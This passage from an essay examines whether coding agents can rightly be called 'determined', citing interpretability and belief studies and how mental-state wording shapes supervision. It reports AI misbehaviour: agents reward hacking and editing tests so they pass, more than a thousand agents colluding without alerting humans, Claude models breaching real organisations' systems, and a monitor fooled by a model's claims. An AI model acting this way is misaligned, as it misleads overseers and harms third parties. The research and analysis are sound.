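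By that standard, a script that makes at most 37 attempts has no desires, because anyone who has read its code can predict everything it does. A developer who reads the code of an agent's harness can learn that a run continues until the model outputs a message with no tool call, but not what the next call will be. If she assumes that the agent wants the tests to pass and that it believes the fault is in the date parser, she can predict that it will open the parser, and that it will search for the file if somebody has moved it.

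The same standard can count against calling a model determined. Re-prompts led Gemma 4 12B to make a payment that lacked a signature, but not when the user had stated the rule requiring one in the request. Assuming that the model wanted to do what the user seemed to ask predicts both results better than assuming that it wanted to complete the payment. An interpretivist holds that there is no further fact about what the model wanted, and so would call it obedient in this case, not determined.

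In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Fictional characters raise a similar problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires and then works out, step by step, what each would do. The characters are perfectly interpretable, so interpretivism risks crediting them with minds. To avoid this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the characters to a marionette, whose every movement is explained by way of the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that such a thing has no beliefs or desires of its own.

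Under this condition, a harness that automatically re-prompts a model doesn't make the model a marionette, because the harness has no thoughts. But some researchers compare the model to an author who writes the part of a helpful assistant. If that were literally true, and the model had beliefs about what the assistant would do next, the assistant would be a marionette and any determination would have to belong to the model. Oddly, then, the assistant meets the condition only when the model has no such beliefs.

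### Sentences that do the work of a desire

Representationalism adds a requirement about the system's internal states. On Jerry Fodor's account, a system believes or wants something only if it has an internal state that represents what it believes or wants and that has causal powers. He also requires that the ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires be largely true of such states. Schwitzgebel thinks most philosophers of mind probably hold a view of this kind.

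Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents meet the requirement directly. They discuss the characters in Smallville, a simulated town. Each character runs on a language model and stores its observations, goals and plans as English sentences. One started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident and worked their suggestions into its plans. The stored sentence about the party had a meaning, and its presence helped to cause these actions.

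A coding agent's prompt can contain "make all the tests pass" in the same way. But the sentence is a desire only if it influences behavior as a desire would, and being in the prompt doesn't guarantee that. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents broke rules that were already on their screens. The developer therefore has to check that changing the sentence changes what her agent does. Even if it does, the colleague could compare the sentence to a note on a fridge, which gets people to buy milk only because they read it and already want to help. A representationalist who accepts the comparison has to look for the desire inside the model.

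Other theories make the third premise harder to satisfy. Psychofunctionalism defines beliefs and desires by the roles they play in the best scientific theory of human cognition. An AI agent works so differently from a brain that it might have neither. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, which is sensible because many theories require both.

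### A machine with every answer stored

Block argues that no behavioural disposition is enough for intelligence, by which he means having any thought or reason. He imagines a machine that takes part in typed conversations of limited length. There are only finitely many of these, so its programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and outputs the next line. It would answer any question as an intelligent person might, but Block concludes that it isn't intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking.

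A coding agent that worked from a lookup table would have a sensible next step stored for every possible record of tool calls and results. It would change its methods after failures and report contradictory tests, so it would have all the behavioural dispositions of a determined agent. Nobody could build the table, because even if each attempt had only ten possible results, it would need about $10^{37}$ entries to cover thirty-seven attempts. The example still counts against the claim that determination consists in such dispositions, since it is hard to believe that the table would want anything if it existed.

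Narrow dispositionalists can answer that they also count cognitive dispositions, such as a tendency to draw new conclusions from existing beliefs. The table goes straight from a record to the next step, with no beliefs in between for such a tendency to connect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could call it a marionette, because the programmers' thoughts about each output explain that output. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, without appeal to its internal processes. He compares it to a man reciting love poetry that someone whispers to him. Ben-Yami seems to count the origin of the words as part of the behaviour, which concedes much of what Block wanted.

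A language model is not such a table, because its weights could store only a tiny fraction of the $10^{37}$ entries. It must compute most of its responses in some more general way. This removes one reason to deny that an agent could be determined, but it doesn't show that any agent is. Block also argues that if we met Martians who behaved as we do, and then learned that their minds processed information differently, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. So the processing inside a model matters, but it needn't resemble a person's.

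### "Desperate" inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and found a pattern of internal activity for each:

1. The model wrote short stories in which a character feels the emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics.
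2. The researchers fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activity, averaging over each story from the fiftieth token onwards.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

Each word gets an emotion vector, whose strength researchers could measure on any text. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

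The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity to change what it does. The model chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an option raised that option's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that the model had picked half the time would be picked about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

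Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a task in which the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The cheat relied on a mathematical property that all the test inputs happened to share, so it passed the tests without working for lists in general. The vector subsided once the cheat had passed.

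Across a set of similar impossible tasks, steering with "desperate" made cheating more common and steering with "calm" made it less common. With "calm" turned down, the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Turning "desperate" up increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so a developer who watches the log for signs of panic would miss those cases.

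This is far better evidence about an agent's state after repeated failure than Canyon Road's description of undiminished optimism. The model's weights stay the same from the first attempt to the thirty-seventh, but its internal activity can change as the record of failures grows. The emotion vectors differ mainly along a dimension that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, so researchers could use the same method to check whether an agent's "optimism" stays level.

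Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and arise from internal representations of the emotion concept. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and their experiments couldn't support that claim, because they measured only the patterns' causes and effects. They also found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the text at hand, including that of a character in a story, and show no lasting mood in the assistant. Unlike a person, who can stay desperate all afternoon, the model represents desperation afresh where the text calls for it, although it has access to its earlier representations.

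The vector labeled "desperate" may represent something closer to urgency, since it also makes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Steering shows that adding this pattern increases cheating, but not how much of the cheating in ordinary runs the pattern causes.

Anthropic argues that calling a model "desperate" points to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity". Unless someone has measured that pattern, though, a developer who applies the word after reading a log is guessing that the pattern is there.

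For a representationalist, the study partially supports the third premise, because the model has internal states that have recognisable content and affect its choices. But a representation of desperation is not a desire for the tests to pass. To call an agent determined, a representationalist would have to find a state that represents the agent's goal, persists when the agent changes methods, and stops guiding action once the agent concludes that the goal is impossible.

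### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have beliefs by examining their answers. If a model believes something to some degree, that one degree of belief should explain many different answers about it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts, three about how likely something was and thirteen that called for a decision.

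They assumed that the model has a hidden degree of belief $z$ in each case, and that the chance of its saying yes to decision $j$ is given by

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{1-\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

A stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case in an area, so only $z$ can explain differences between cases, such as two patients. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

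For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models did much worse on all these measures.

Some of the decisions presented the same problem in different words. One prompt told the model to say yes if the probability was above a third. Another penalised a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. In all three, an agent that maximises its expected score should say yes when $z$ is above $1/3$. The strongest models came close to this threshold with all three prompts, while weaker ones often bet only at a higher probability.

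There is decent evidence that capable models have the dispositions that go with belief, at least on single questions. Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They are right, although an interpretivist who accepted the results would have little basis for that denial.

The results don't extend to desire. Many of the prompts told the models what to aim at and how bad each mistake would be, which made it possible to measure their beliefs. Because Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, a test of desire would have to supply the beliefs and measure the desire. The developer could tell her agent exactly which edit would make the tests pass and which would make the function correct, then see which it chose as she varied the wording and the drawbacks of each edit. She would also have to follow the choice over a long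 run, since determination means holding to a goal.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, which suggests that the run matters as well as the model. If desires vary in the same way, an agent might be determined to make the tests pass in one run but not in another, even with the same weights and the same task.

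### Fragile behaviour and training on human text

Sceptics have more general arguments against attributing minds to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them and finds neither decisive.

One argument treats fragile behaviour as evidence against understanding. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, she probably doesn't understand arithmetic. Language models also fail in surprising places. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead.

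Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure is evidence against an ability only if lacking the ability best explains the failure. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, so its problem is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although Noah built the ark.

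This reply works better for abilities than for desires. A tired person may fail a test on something she understands well. But if an agent drops its goal whenever the user rewords the task, it is hard to see how it still has the goal. Perhaps the new wording masks the desire, as packing masks a glass's fragility. If so, there should be something the developer can remove to bring the behaviour back.

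Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even if a model stays consistent through a long dialogue, users may still be wrong to attribute a mind to it, because better performance could just make the illusion stronger. That is possible, but a sceptic who treats fragile behaviour as evidence against a mind should treat robust behaviour as at least weak evidence for one.

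The other argument is based on how models are trained. People write "I won't give up" in many contexts, so a model that has learned to predict their writing will produce the sentence whether or not it wants anything. A desire therefore seems unnecessary to explain the sentence. Emily Bender and colleagues went further in 2021 and argued that text from such a model can't come from any intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

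Grzankowski and colleagues answer that two explanations compete only if accepting one means rejecting the other. A neurological account of why somebody reached for a glass of water doesn't show that she wasn't thirsty. Learning to predict text may also involve learning to reason, because the next word is sometimes the conclusion of an argument. The explanation "it was trained to predict text" would fit any output, so it doesn't help forecast what a model will do. Bender and colleagues would have to show that training could not have produced a model of what other people think, which is difficult.

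They concede that training on human text, rather than real experience, may explain why models report experiences. That explanation could account for the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked", but not for the thirty-seventh attempt, which no one would expect just from knowing that a model learned from human text.

A more specific account of training is harder to dismiss as uninformative, because it makes predictions that could be false. If an agent was trained only on tasks it could solve, for example, we would expect it to keep editing when two tests contradict each other. The agent may still have a desire, since training can produce one, as when years of reward for good marks make a student want good marks. The two explanations differ when the training predicts behavior that the desire doesn't. If an agent wrote that no solution existed and then made twenty more edits aimed at finding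 one, it would be better described as having a habit than a goal.

### Quasi-desires

Grzankowski et al. adopt a view they call modest inflationism. They think we may attribute beliefs and desires to a language model if it meets the conditions of a plausible, undemanding account of those states and we say which account we mean. For example, they would call a state that met Fodor's conditions an "F-belief", which is thinner than a human belief but still genuinely mental. The colleague will object that he disputes precisely that such a state is genuinely mental. Grzankowski et al. are much more cautious about consciousness.

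In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that the models we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretivists define a belief, but offers the definition as a stipulation rather than a theory of what beliefs are. A developer can then say that her agent quasi-wants the tests to pass, and a colleague can agree without accepting that it really wants anything. Chalmers attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which fits the finding that beliefs vary from run to run.

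Adding "quasi-" to "determined" changes none of the developer's forecasts, but it doesn't specify how the agent differs from a determined person. A quasi-determined agent might keep its goal through thirty failures and then lose it when the harness replaces its history with a summary, whereas a determined person wouldn't forget their goal because someone had summarized their notes. The developer needs a list of such differences whether or not she uses the prefix.

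### What would matter to the agent

Saying that an agent has a quasi-desire also leaves open whether stopping the agent could be bad for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those in Smallville may well have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. Whether their argument applies to a coding agent depends on what we mean by calling it "persistent" or "determined".

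A record of behaviour has no bearing on welfare, since having made thirty-seven attempts doesn't make another attempt good for anyone. A thin disposition isn't enough either, because a thermostat has one and has no interest in a warm room. The stronger reading of "determined" matters on desire-satisfaction theories, which hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If the agent literally wants the tests to pass, a developer who stops it at attempt 36 frustrates that desire.

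Chris Heathwood's version of the theory would spare her most of this worry. He distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only attraction counts. In Warren Quinn's example, a man feels driven to turn on any radio he sees. Turning one on does him no good, because the result doesn't appeal to him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to an action when it reasons from its basic goals to that action, rather than acting from compulsion or habit. An agent that worked out a new method would then qualify, unlike one that reran the same command. This test seems too generous, because Quinn's man could draw up an ingenious plan to reach a radio in a locked room and still get no good from turning it on.

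The words "curious" and "desperate" matter on other theories of well-being. Objective-list theories count things such as knowledge and achievement as good for whoever has them, so an agent might benefit from finding something out whether or not it was curious. Hedonists count only pleasure as good and only pain as bad. If pleasure and pain are felt experiences, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that agents have them. If pleasure is instead a favourable attitude to how things are, agents may be capable of it. If pain has to be felt, a high reading on the "desperate" vector would be bad for the model only if the model suffered, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether it does.

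Critics hold that nothing can be good or bad for a being without consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask them to imagine a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then to give it one constant experience of a plain white field. That experience hardly seems enough to make the creature's satisfied desires count towards its welfare. A critic can agree but reply that this was the wrong experience to add. Eden Lin, for example, proposes that the kinds of desire and knowledge that matter for welfare require consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this ad hoc. Lin's proposal still shows that the dispute over welfare depends on the choice between narrow and wide accounts of desire, which experiments on behaviour can't decide.

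Since we may never be certain, they recommend extreme caution. For a coding agent with contradictory tests, some caution would require very little. If the agent wants the tests to pass no matter what, that desire will be frustrated unless it cheats. If it wants them to pass only as long as they describe what the user needs, the desire ends when it finds the contradiction, so it can hand over the task without frustrating that desire.

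## How the choice of words affects people who build and supervise agents

A colleague asks a developer how her agent's weekend run went, and she replies, "It was determined to finish." Whether or not that is true, her answer could change what he does next. He might expect the agent to work just as long on his own project, or trust it with more than he otherwise would. If the run broke something, he might look for the cause in the agent's character and overlook the instructions she gave it, and he might choose a different remedy.

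The same word can help a supervisor in one way and harm them in another. Calling an agent reckless would probably make a supervisor check its work more carefully, but it could also keep them from noticing that the harness had re-prompted the agent all weekend. Most experiments have measured trust or general attitudes, while researchers have mostly argued about predictions and causes.

### What people predict

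The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. He called such names wishful mnemonics. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he should prove, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested that the programmer call the loop G0034 and see whether he could persuade anyone that it understood something. He also thought the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, would have caused less needless excitement if its name had been the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

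If an engineer adds a harness option called "determination" that re-prompts the model up to three times, a colleague who sees the name may expect the agent to look for a new method when the old one fails, but nothing in the code makes it do so. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, refusing to let gpt-5.4 stop mainly increased its duplicate submissions. The colleague would predict the agent's behavior better if the option were called "maximum re-prompts".

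John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended using mental words for machines in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He even said that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. He thought these descriptions were easiest to justify for machines whose structure is known, but most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely.

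McDermott and McCarthy disagree less than it seems. McDermott warned programmers about choosing names before they have any evidence, while McCarthy's standard requires evidence that the description works. Both points apply to agents. Engineers wrote the harness and can read it, so a mental word for one of its settings adds nothing and may mislead. But nobody coded the model's tendency to retry, and a mental word for that tendency might meet McCarthy's standard if it leads to accurate predictions.

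A mental word can also lead people to unintentionally apply assumptions about humans to agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had doubted that large numbers of agents would conspire to cheat, because only one would need to report the others. In the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand agents used the improvised message board and none alerted a human. Patel conceded in a later interview that he had been wrong.

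Patel's expectation that at least one agent would report the scheme would have been sensible for a thousand people. In an invented example, each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is $0.99^{1200}$, or about six in a million, if they decide independently, but 99% if they all decide alike. Copies of one model with nearly the same prompt are likely to be closer to the second case, and Patel now thinks he underrated this. A supervisor who calls her agents a team may count on the mutual checks that a human team provides, even if she describes each agent accurately.

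### Where people look for causes

Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, objects that journalists covering the same incident wrote about the agents' apparent motives and left out what people had trained them to do. He cites a *New York Times* article that described models as giving in to "peer pressure". A job advertisement for one of OpenAI's training teams, by contrast, described the product as "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents. Breunig argues that the attack combined abilities that companies had deliberately developed. He wants people to ask first what the developers trained and rewarded, what instructions and harness they supplied, and what they failed to constrain.

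These questions can lead to remedies. Breunig points out that a short instruction against reward hacking reduced its rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 52% to 18%. Someone who blamed the hacking on a dishonest character might not have thought to ask the model to stop.

Breunig uses the word "persistent" himself, but he objects to stories in which only the model does anything. "The agent kept attacking" and "OpenAI trained an agent to keep trying, and it kept attacking" describe the same agent, but only the second points the reader to OpenAI's role. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar may add to the problem, since an active verb such as "says" can make its subject seem like an intentional speaker.

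Companies can have an interest in describing models as the actors. Professor Ann Dooms argues on the website of her university, the VUB in Brussels, that OpenAI encouraged the human-like framing by reporting on the incident as though models that had "gone rogue" were the main actors. This framing makes the product look powerful and draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

People can talk about an agent's motives and still consider its training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a proposal in July 2026 for independent investigations of incidents of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete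 transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to find out what difference those parts made.

METR's questions therefore include most of Breunig's. They also include a step between the training and the attack, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the incident, explains why in her interview with Patel. Training seems to have rewarded parts of the agents' behaviour, but it can't have directly rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had not carried it out during training. Cotra thinks the agents were pursuing a goal creatively, with hypotheses about how the scorer worked and backup plans for fooling it, and that it would be silly not to speak of goals.

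Cotra's claim can be tested by observing an agent when none of the actions it was rewarded for is available. If the agent has a goal, it should look for another route, whereas a list of rewarded actions doesn't predict what it will do. METR couldn't run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

*Model Incrimination* sets out a general procedure for investigating why a model acted as it did. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change its environment to test them. The paper tries this on six set-ups in which models behave in worrying ways. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't show bad intent, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has largely turned up benign explanations. So a motive given in an early incident report should be treated as a guess. The same applies to the explanation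 that "it was only following its training", which can also be wrong in a particular case.

Before these incidents, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues had made a broader criticism in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025). They compared research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers don't share) with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. In both fields, they argued, researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

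Washoe, a chimpanzee in the ape language research, signed "water" and "bird" when she was near a swan. Some people took this as a new compound word, but Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project, pointed out that she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. The word "scheming" can likewise lead readers to assume a connection between two observations. If an agent disables a monitor and later writes that it doesn't know what happened, a reader may assume that both actions were part of a plan.

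Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is strongest against isolated examples and weaker against investigations that change one thing at a time and rerun the model, which is much of what they asked for. They also did not argue that AI systems can't scheme. An experiment can correctly conclude that a mental-state word applies, even if that word is a bad way to describe the observations the experiment starts from.

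### Which remedy people choose

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) uses a psychological term, "context anxiety", for a practical fault. After moving its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition noticed that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to believe that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left.

Cognition's engineers first tried to override the behavior with prompts. Reminders at the start weren't enough, so they added more at the end. They then found that they could give the model a million-token window but cap its actual use at 200,000. At 150,000 tokens, the model would have 85% of its window left, rather than the quarter it would have with a 200,000-token window. Cognition reports that the model then behaved normally.

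The trick was also a rough test of whether the shortcuts came from the length of the prompt, which can make a model perform worse, or from the model's estimate of the remaining space. The prompt could still grow to 200,000 tokens after the change, so if the shortcuts disappeared, the model's estimate is a better explanation. Cognition gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how completely they disappeared.

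Cognition doesn't say whether the word "anxiety" led to the fix, or whether it chose the word before or after finding the trick. The useful idea seems to have been that the model held a mistaken belief. Cognition noticed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and an engineer who knew only that could have thought of giving it a larger apparent limit. An engineer who thought of the model as anxious might just as easily have tried to reassure it. The case supports McCarthy, since describing what the model believed was useful for repairing the system, but it gives little support to describing the model's emotions.

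The word "anxiety" would add information if the same shortcuts also appeared under other kinds of pressure, such as a deadline. An example in Anthropic's study of emotion representations in the same model gives some reason to check. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model registered how much of its token budget it was using. This is only one example, and Cognition didn't measure the vector. But if the vector is connected to the shortcuts, enlarging the context window removes one trigger and leaves the others. A developer who had written "context anxiety" in her notes might look for those other triggers, which she probably wouldn't do if she had written "underestimates remaining tokens".

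Anthropic argues more generally that people who refuse to reason about models in human terms are likely to miss or misunderstand important behaviour. It accepts that attributing emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or excessive attachment. Its own study is decent evidence that the vocabulary is useful in research, because the researchers found the patterns by starting from a list of emotion words, even though the steering experiments would have given the same results if they had numbered the patterns instead of naming them.

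The vocabulary also led Anthropic to propose remedies that Breunig's questions might not have produced. Developers could watch for spikes in desperation as an early warning, or teach a model not to associate failed tests with desperation. Anthropic warns against training models not to express emotion, because they might learn to hide the underlying pattern. These are only proposals, and developers who rent a model from another company usually can't measure its internal activity.

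Anthropic changed its description of a set of incidents in 2026, and the change was directly relevant to what needed fixing. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems through an internet connection that, according to their prompts, they didn't have. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic called them misalignment and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

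If a model attacks a real company only because it thinks the company is simulated, the obvious remedies are to isolate the test properly and to make clear what is real. These remedies will help less if the model carries on regardless of the evidence. Anthropic tested whether evidence changed the models' behaviour by editing it at points in the original transcripts and rerunning the models from there. Making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

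Describing the agent's belief predicted Opus 4.7's behaviour well but Mythos 5's poorly. Anthropic has since added pre-release tests for such behaviour, and is changing its training environments and isolating its tests better. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the old remedies are still useful alongside those the new description added.

One of the two faults in the new description is "recklessness", which Anthropic defines as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. This definition describes a disposition, and it also fits the agents that Canyon Road called determined and not reckless. The two companies use opposite words for much the same pattern, and a manager who reads "reckless" is surely more likely to ask for a limit on the agent than one who reads "determined".

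### How much people trust the agent

Experiments have given only weak support to the idea, common among critics of human-like language, that it makes people trust AI systems too much. In "From 'AI' to Probabilistic Automation" (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human-like terms and some not. Overall, people didn't trust the products more when the descriptions were human-like. The kind of product, combined with the kind of human-like wording, seemed to matter more.

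John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The choice of word made no significant difference to judgements about particular driving scenarios, but readers of the "trustworthy" version rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. A word may therefore change people's general impression of a system without changing what they think it should do.

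Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of opinions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, though they didn't measure trust directly. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, in a human-like or a plain version. For example, readers of the human-like version were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain version were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

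The wording made little or no difference to the readers' opinions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's effect on society. A conventional comparison of the 366 people who read human-like versions with the 352 who read plain ones would usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Smaller effects are possible and could matter if people read such language every day.

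The result on responsibility is particularly relevant to Breunig's complaint. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm. The plain text on recommendation systems also described companies as the ones acting, as Breunig would like, with phrases such as "companies use them to strongly influence what you buy". If a few pages of such language noticeably shifted readers' blame between the AI system and its developer, these rankings could reasonably have been expected to show it. But the texts were general explanations, and a vivid news story about one attack might have more effect because it gives the reader a particular culprit.

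A fifth group of 97 people read articles on the dangers of AI, and their opinions did change substantially. They also described a conversation with a chatbot in more human-like terms. So people may speak of AI as if it had a mind partly because it alarms them. Or they may have picked up the language from the articles, which Hou and colleagues hadn't edited.

None of these experiments involved developers supervising an agent, and no one appears to have tested how words like "determined" affect such developers. Researchers could easily test this by giving developers the same code change with one of two summaries, "the agent was determined to finish" or "the agent made 37 attempts", and recording how much of the code they checked and whether they limited the agent's next run. If 50% of one group and 65% of the other set a limit, the study would need about 170 developers per group to have an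 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Mental-state language has already misled automated supervisors in a test. Anthropic checked whether some newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed. In this case an AI was misled by an agent's statements about its own situation, but a human who reads only the agent's final summary could make the same mistake.

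### What developers do now

Many experienced developers don't rely on a general impression of an agent to decide how closely to check it. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with coding agents for about 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. The developers gave their agents an average of 2.1 steps to carry out per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at once.

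Some of the developers in the survey used human language about their agents. One recommended treating AI as "a smart kid" who knows nothing about the user or the outside world. Another told an agent to "chill out and stop claiming victory so soon". Neither description is likely to encourage blind trust. Someone who thinks of an agent as a clever child will explain things to it carefully, and someone who thinks it celebrates too early will run the tests himself. Which human trait people attribute to an agent may matter more than whether they attribute one. "Determined" is more likely to encourage blind trust because it is usually praise.

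Two remarks can't establish much, however, and both developers may already have been careful before they chose their words. Only about 6% of the people invited to the survey replied, and Huang and colleagues deliberately recruited people likely to be having some success with agents. The study didn't test whether different wording led to different supervision.

The observations also date from August to October 2025 and mostly concern short pieces of work. A developer who approves two steps at a time sees what the agent did and has little use for a description of its character. The Claude runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody can watch every step of a run that long while doing another job, so the supervisor depends much more on a summary, and its wording matters more.

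### Rewriting "it was determined to finish"

Suppose the developer's weekend run was on the task with two contradictory tests. Her colleague has only her word for how it went. Since the tests now pass, he accepts the changes and gives the agent another long job. He might instead have set a limit on it, because she hasn't told him what the determination led to. A log entry would have helped him more:

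> From 02:10 to 05:46 on Saturday, the agent worked on a task to make all the tests pass. It edited the search code 36 times, and a test failed each time. After failures 9, 21 and 30, the model output a closing message reporting that two tests conflict, and the harness re-prompted it each time. The 37th edit changed the expected result in one of the tests, and all the tests passed.

After reading this, he restores the test and asks the user which of the two expected results is right. He also has good reason to doubt that "determined" describes the model, because without the re-prompts the run would have ended after nine failures with an accurate report.

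The entry doesn't show whether Saturday's run was typical. To find out, the developer repeats the task 40 times from the same starting point and writes a disposition statement:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Bearer | This version of the model in this harness, with a completion instruction and up to three re-prompts |
| Trigger | A failed test on this task, with budget left |
| Response and rate | Another edit after 1,170 of 1,300 failures (90%); a closing message after the other 130 (10%) |
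| Stopping condition | The fourth closing message (28 of 40 runs), or all tests passing, which happened only after the agent changed a test (12 of 40) |

Her colleague can now compare remedies before trying them. In four of the 12 runs with a changed test, the agent changed it before any re-prompt. Re-prompts can't affect a run before the first closing message, provided that the model has no information about them in advance. If he turns off the re-prompts, he can expect a changed test in about four runs out of 40 instead of 12. Runs would also end after an average of about ten failures or fewer, compared with 32.5 now.

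Four runs are not many to base a forecast on, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The developer would be wise to make the test files read-only as well. He would then have to measure again, because an agent that can't change a test may look for another shortcut.

The statement took 40 runs to produce and leaves out what happened on Saturday, so the colleague still needs the log entry to know which test to restore. It also covers only one task, so he can't use it to predict what the agent will do if a file is missing or a permission is refused.

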